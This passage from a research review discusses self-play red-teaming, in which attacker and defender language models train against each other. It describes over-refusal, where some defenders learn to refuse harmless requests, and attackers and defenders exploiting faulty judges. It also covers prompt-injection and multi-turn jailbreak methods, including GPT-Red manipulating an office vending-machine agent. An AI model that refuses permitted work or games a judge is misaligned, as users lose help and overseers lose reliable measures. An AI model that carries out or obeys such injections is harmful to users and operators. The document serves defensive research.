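In a June 2026 study, Bullwinkel and colleagues used GRPO to train both the attacker and the defender. They first trained the attacker alone, then alternated between the two models every ten updates. They rewarded the defender, Qwen2.5-7B, for safe replies to attacks and helpful replies to harmless requests. The study also covers multi-turn attackers, but it reports only on defenders trained against single-message attackers.

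The comparison includes AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). AdvGame trains two separate models together, using a preference method related to DPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam from that paper.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | XSTest prompts answered |
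|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame produced the safest defender, but that defender wrongly refused almost one in five XSTest prompts. The GRPO defenders did much better on XSTest but resisted fewer attacks. Their knowledge and reasoning scores hardly differed from the untrained model's.

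Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that training against a more capable attacker makes the defender more robust. Attack success rates fell on all three tests when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter attacker with the 14-billion-parameter one. But the defender also refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from 4.4% with the smaller attacker and 0.8% before training, so some of the added safety may come from a general tendency to refuse.

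In the Self-RedTeam row, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the Qwen model answered fell by 13 points, but the method's developers, Liu and colleagues, report that it rose from 94.8% to 96.0% for the same model. Paulus and colleagues may have tested an earlier version without the practice on ordinary answers. Given this discrepancy, a single table is weak evidence for ranking these defences.

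### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published GPT-Red in July 2026. They describe it as the largest documented safety training run for a language model, using about as much computation as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. The attacker started from GPT-5.5.

GPT-Red plants instructions in emails, web pages, images or code files (indirect prompt injection) and writes user messages that try to override the developer's instructions (direct prompt injection). It also trains on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, including multi-turn ones in which it steers the conversation for several turns before making the harmful request. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has so far trained less on multi-turn attacks and content jailbreaks than on the rest.

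One round of training works as follows.

1. The program picks a task and one of several defenders.
2. It gives the attacker a goal and a place to write, such as one search result.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
4. The program checks that the attack obeys the rules, and an invalid attack scores 0.
5. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place.
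6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. Both models then learn from the result.

In its trial attacks, GPT-Red gets more information than an ordinary user has, sometimes including everything the defender did and the probabilities of the defender's words. A prompted attacker that used feedback to refine its attacks between attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of queries in independent attempts.

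To test whether the attacker needs to adapt, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model to resist direct prompt injections from one of three attackers. The first was frozen, the second was frozen but could query the defender and refine its attacks, and the third trained alongside the defender in self-play. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose fastest and ended highest when it trained with the third. An attacker that trained against a frozen defender did well against that defender but worse against unfamiliar ones. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker apparently kept its ability to exploit old weaknesses as it learned new ones.

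This result agrees with Self-RedTeam's comparison of self-play and fixed attacks, and comes from a different team and kind of attack. But many direct injections break a rule a program can check, such as never revealing a code, whereas jailbreak rewards depend on a model's judgment of harm, which makes it easier for both attacker and defender to exploit the judge.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time, partly on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. GPT-5.6 did not take part in the self-play described above.

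Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held one dataset from each broad area, and all of agentic coding, out of training for use as tests. Robustness rose above 50% on these tests, and to 89% on the best. In a separate exercise with unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate was below 4%, even though it could query GPT-5.6 and adapt its attacks. After the team corrected one grading error, the results also showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a public competition in 2025.

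The exercise with an adapting attacker is stronger evidence than results on a fixed set of old attacks, although GPT-Red also supplied the training material. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways, OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2, and the comparison includes no version of GPT-5.6 trained without such attacks. The reported results also concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say they set out to measure wrongful refusals, but their results section gives no figures for these or for multi-turn jailbreaks.

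### How joint training goes wrong

If the attacker or the defender is much stronger than the other, both can stop learning. Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds in 2% of attempts and the defender learns with GRPO from groups of eight replies. In about 85% of groups, all eight replies are safe, so every advantage is 0 and the defender gets no learning signal from the rewards. At a success rate of 50%, all eight replies have the same outcome in less than 1% of groups.

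Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated when both models started untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. In an ablation with three runs per version, this lowered the final success rate on HarmBench from 7.1% to 4.9% and on WildJailbreak from 32.1% to 21.8%. Three runs are too few to establish the WildJailbreak difference, because the standard deviation without this step was 16.9 points. They also tested normalising each reward separately, which keeps one from outweighing the others. This lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 30.4% to 21.8%, again with wide variation between runs.

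A defender can also learn to refuse everything. Self-RedTeam's rewards show how harmless requests discourage this. The defender gains a point for a safe reply and loses one for a harmful reply. It gains another point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses a point for doing the opposite. (The point values are simplified.) The average scores are then:

| Defender | Only harmful requests | Half harmful, half harmless |
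|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | −2 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | +2 | +1 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | +2 | +2 |

If training uses only harmful requests, a defender that refuses everything can earn the same reward as a sensible one. Adding harmless requests separates the two, but does not always prevent excessive refusals. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning before each reply, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts after self-play, compared with 93.6% with the reasoning. On Qwen2.5-14B, removing the reasoning made only a small difference. Excessive refusals can also occur without self-play. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, a defence that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations. It almost eliminated harmful replies, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered dropped from 92.4% to 0.4%.

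*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward for harmful requests as well. Its defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe reply that still offers useful guidance. Under Self-RedTeam's rules, that last kind of reply to a harmful request scores lower than a refusal. After ten rounds, attack success on Qwen3-14B fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, another safety test. Scores in coding, science and mathematics barely changed, and the score for following instructions fell by 1 point. These ability tests don't count refusals of harmless requests.

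In GPT-Red's injection tasks, defenders get a reward only if they also finish the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing to work. The jailbreak tasks have no such built-in protection against refusal, because the defender's score depends on how little harm its answer contains.

A defender may still learn to resist only the kinds of attack its opponent uses. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this of their own defender, which failed against 24.0% of DAN prompts even after its failure rate on HarmBench had fallen to 4.7%. DAN prompts look different from the few framings their attacker had come to rely on. The larger attacker lowered the DAN rate by less than 2 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The researchers propose adding jailbreaks in other styles from outside sources to the training, but did not test this.

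Tan and colleagues instead penalise attacks that resemble earlier successes and have the attacker face several models at once. They also keep training the judge, using labels voted on by several other models, so that the attacker and defender have less chance to exploit mistakes that a fixed judge would keep making. Their defender improved on four safety benchmarks, but the main results do not separate the effect of these measures from the effect of the rest of the training. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Wallace and colleagues, who also use several defenders, compare defenders that differ only in whether they were trained against narrow or varied attackers.

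Joint training can also teach a defender to satisfy a faulty automatic check. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases in which a reasonable answer violated the literal wording of the check. A defender that trains on enough of these cases may give worse answers while its measured robustness rises.

### The misuse objection

A trained attacker that helps a developer find weaknesses can also help someone else exploit them. It can run cheaply on a single small model, its user needs no skill in writing jailbreaks, and it may work on models it wasn't trained against. Developers who learn of a weakness have to retrain their models to fix it, and already downloaded copies of open-weight models stay vulnerable.

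Misusers already have other tools, including models without safety training, but a published trained attacker would be more effective than those models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several models without safety training as attackers against GPT-4.1, an older commercial model. The best succeeded on 55.0% of HarmBench requests, and most of the others on less than 30%. The best attacker they trained succeeded on 91.0%, so a model that does not refuse to write attacks is a poor substitute for one trained to write them.

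Wallace and colleagues also showed that such an attacker can work outside the laboratory. With permission, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: getting the agent to lower a price, order an expensive item to sell cheaply and cancel another customer's order.

The developers' own answers differ mainly in how much they release.

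| Study | Stated reason | Stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| MTSA | Safer dialogue systems | Published the attacker and its training conversations, and promised unspecified steps against misuse |
| Self-RedTeam | Finding weaknesses early is necessary for strong defences | A safeguarding plan |
| GRPO co-training | Fixing weaknesses before they cause harm | No new datasets, and redacted examples of attacks |
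| AdvGame | Finding failures before release | Recommends keeping attackers, their prompts and training records in controlled settings |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the attacks against less secure models, but say that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is a judgment, since neither they nor the other teams measured the risks. The experiments do support the narrower claim that training against an attacker can make a particular model more resistant to attacks, including some it was not trained on.

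That claim is a stronger reason to build attackers than to publish them. A company that keeps its attacker private still gets the defensive benefit. OpenAI, for example, could use GPT-Red on its own models without releasing it. The argument for publishing is that others benefit too. Smaller developers may not be able to afford the training, and outside researchers need the attackers to check published claims, as the conflicting results for Siren show. But better comparisons between attacks don't necessarily make models safer, and none of these studies documents another developer using a published attacker to strengthen a model.

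Paulus and colleagues recommend controlled access, which would let authorised testers use an attacker without making it available to everyone. It would also slow independent checks, and somebody would have to decide who qualifies for access. Researchers could judge whether full publication is worth the risk by measuring how much a released attacker adds to the prompted attacks already public, and how much safer other developers' models become when trained against it.
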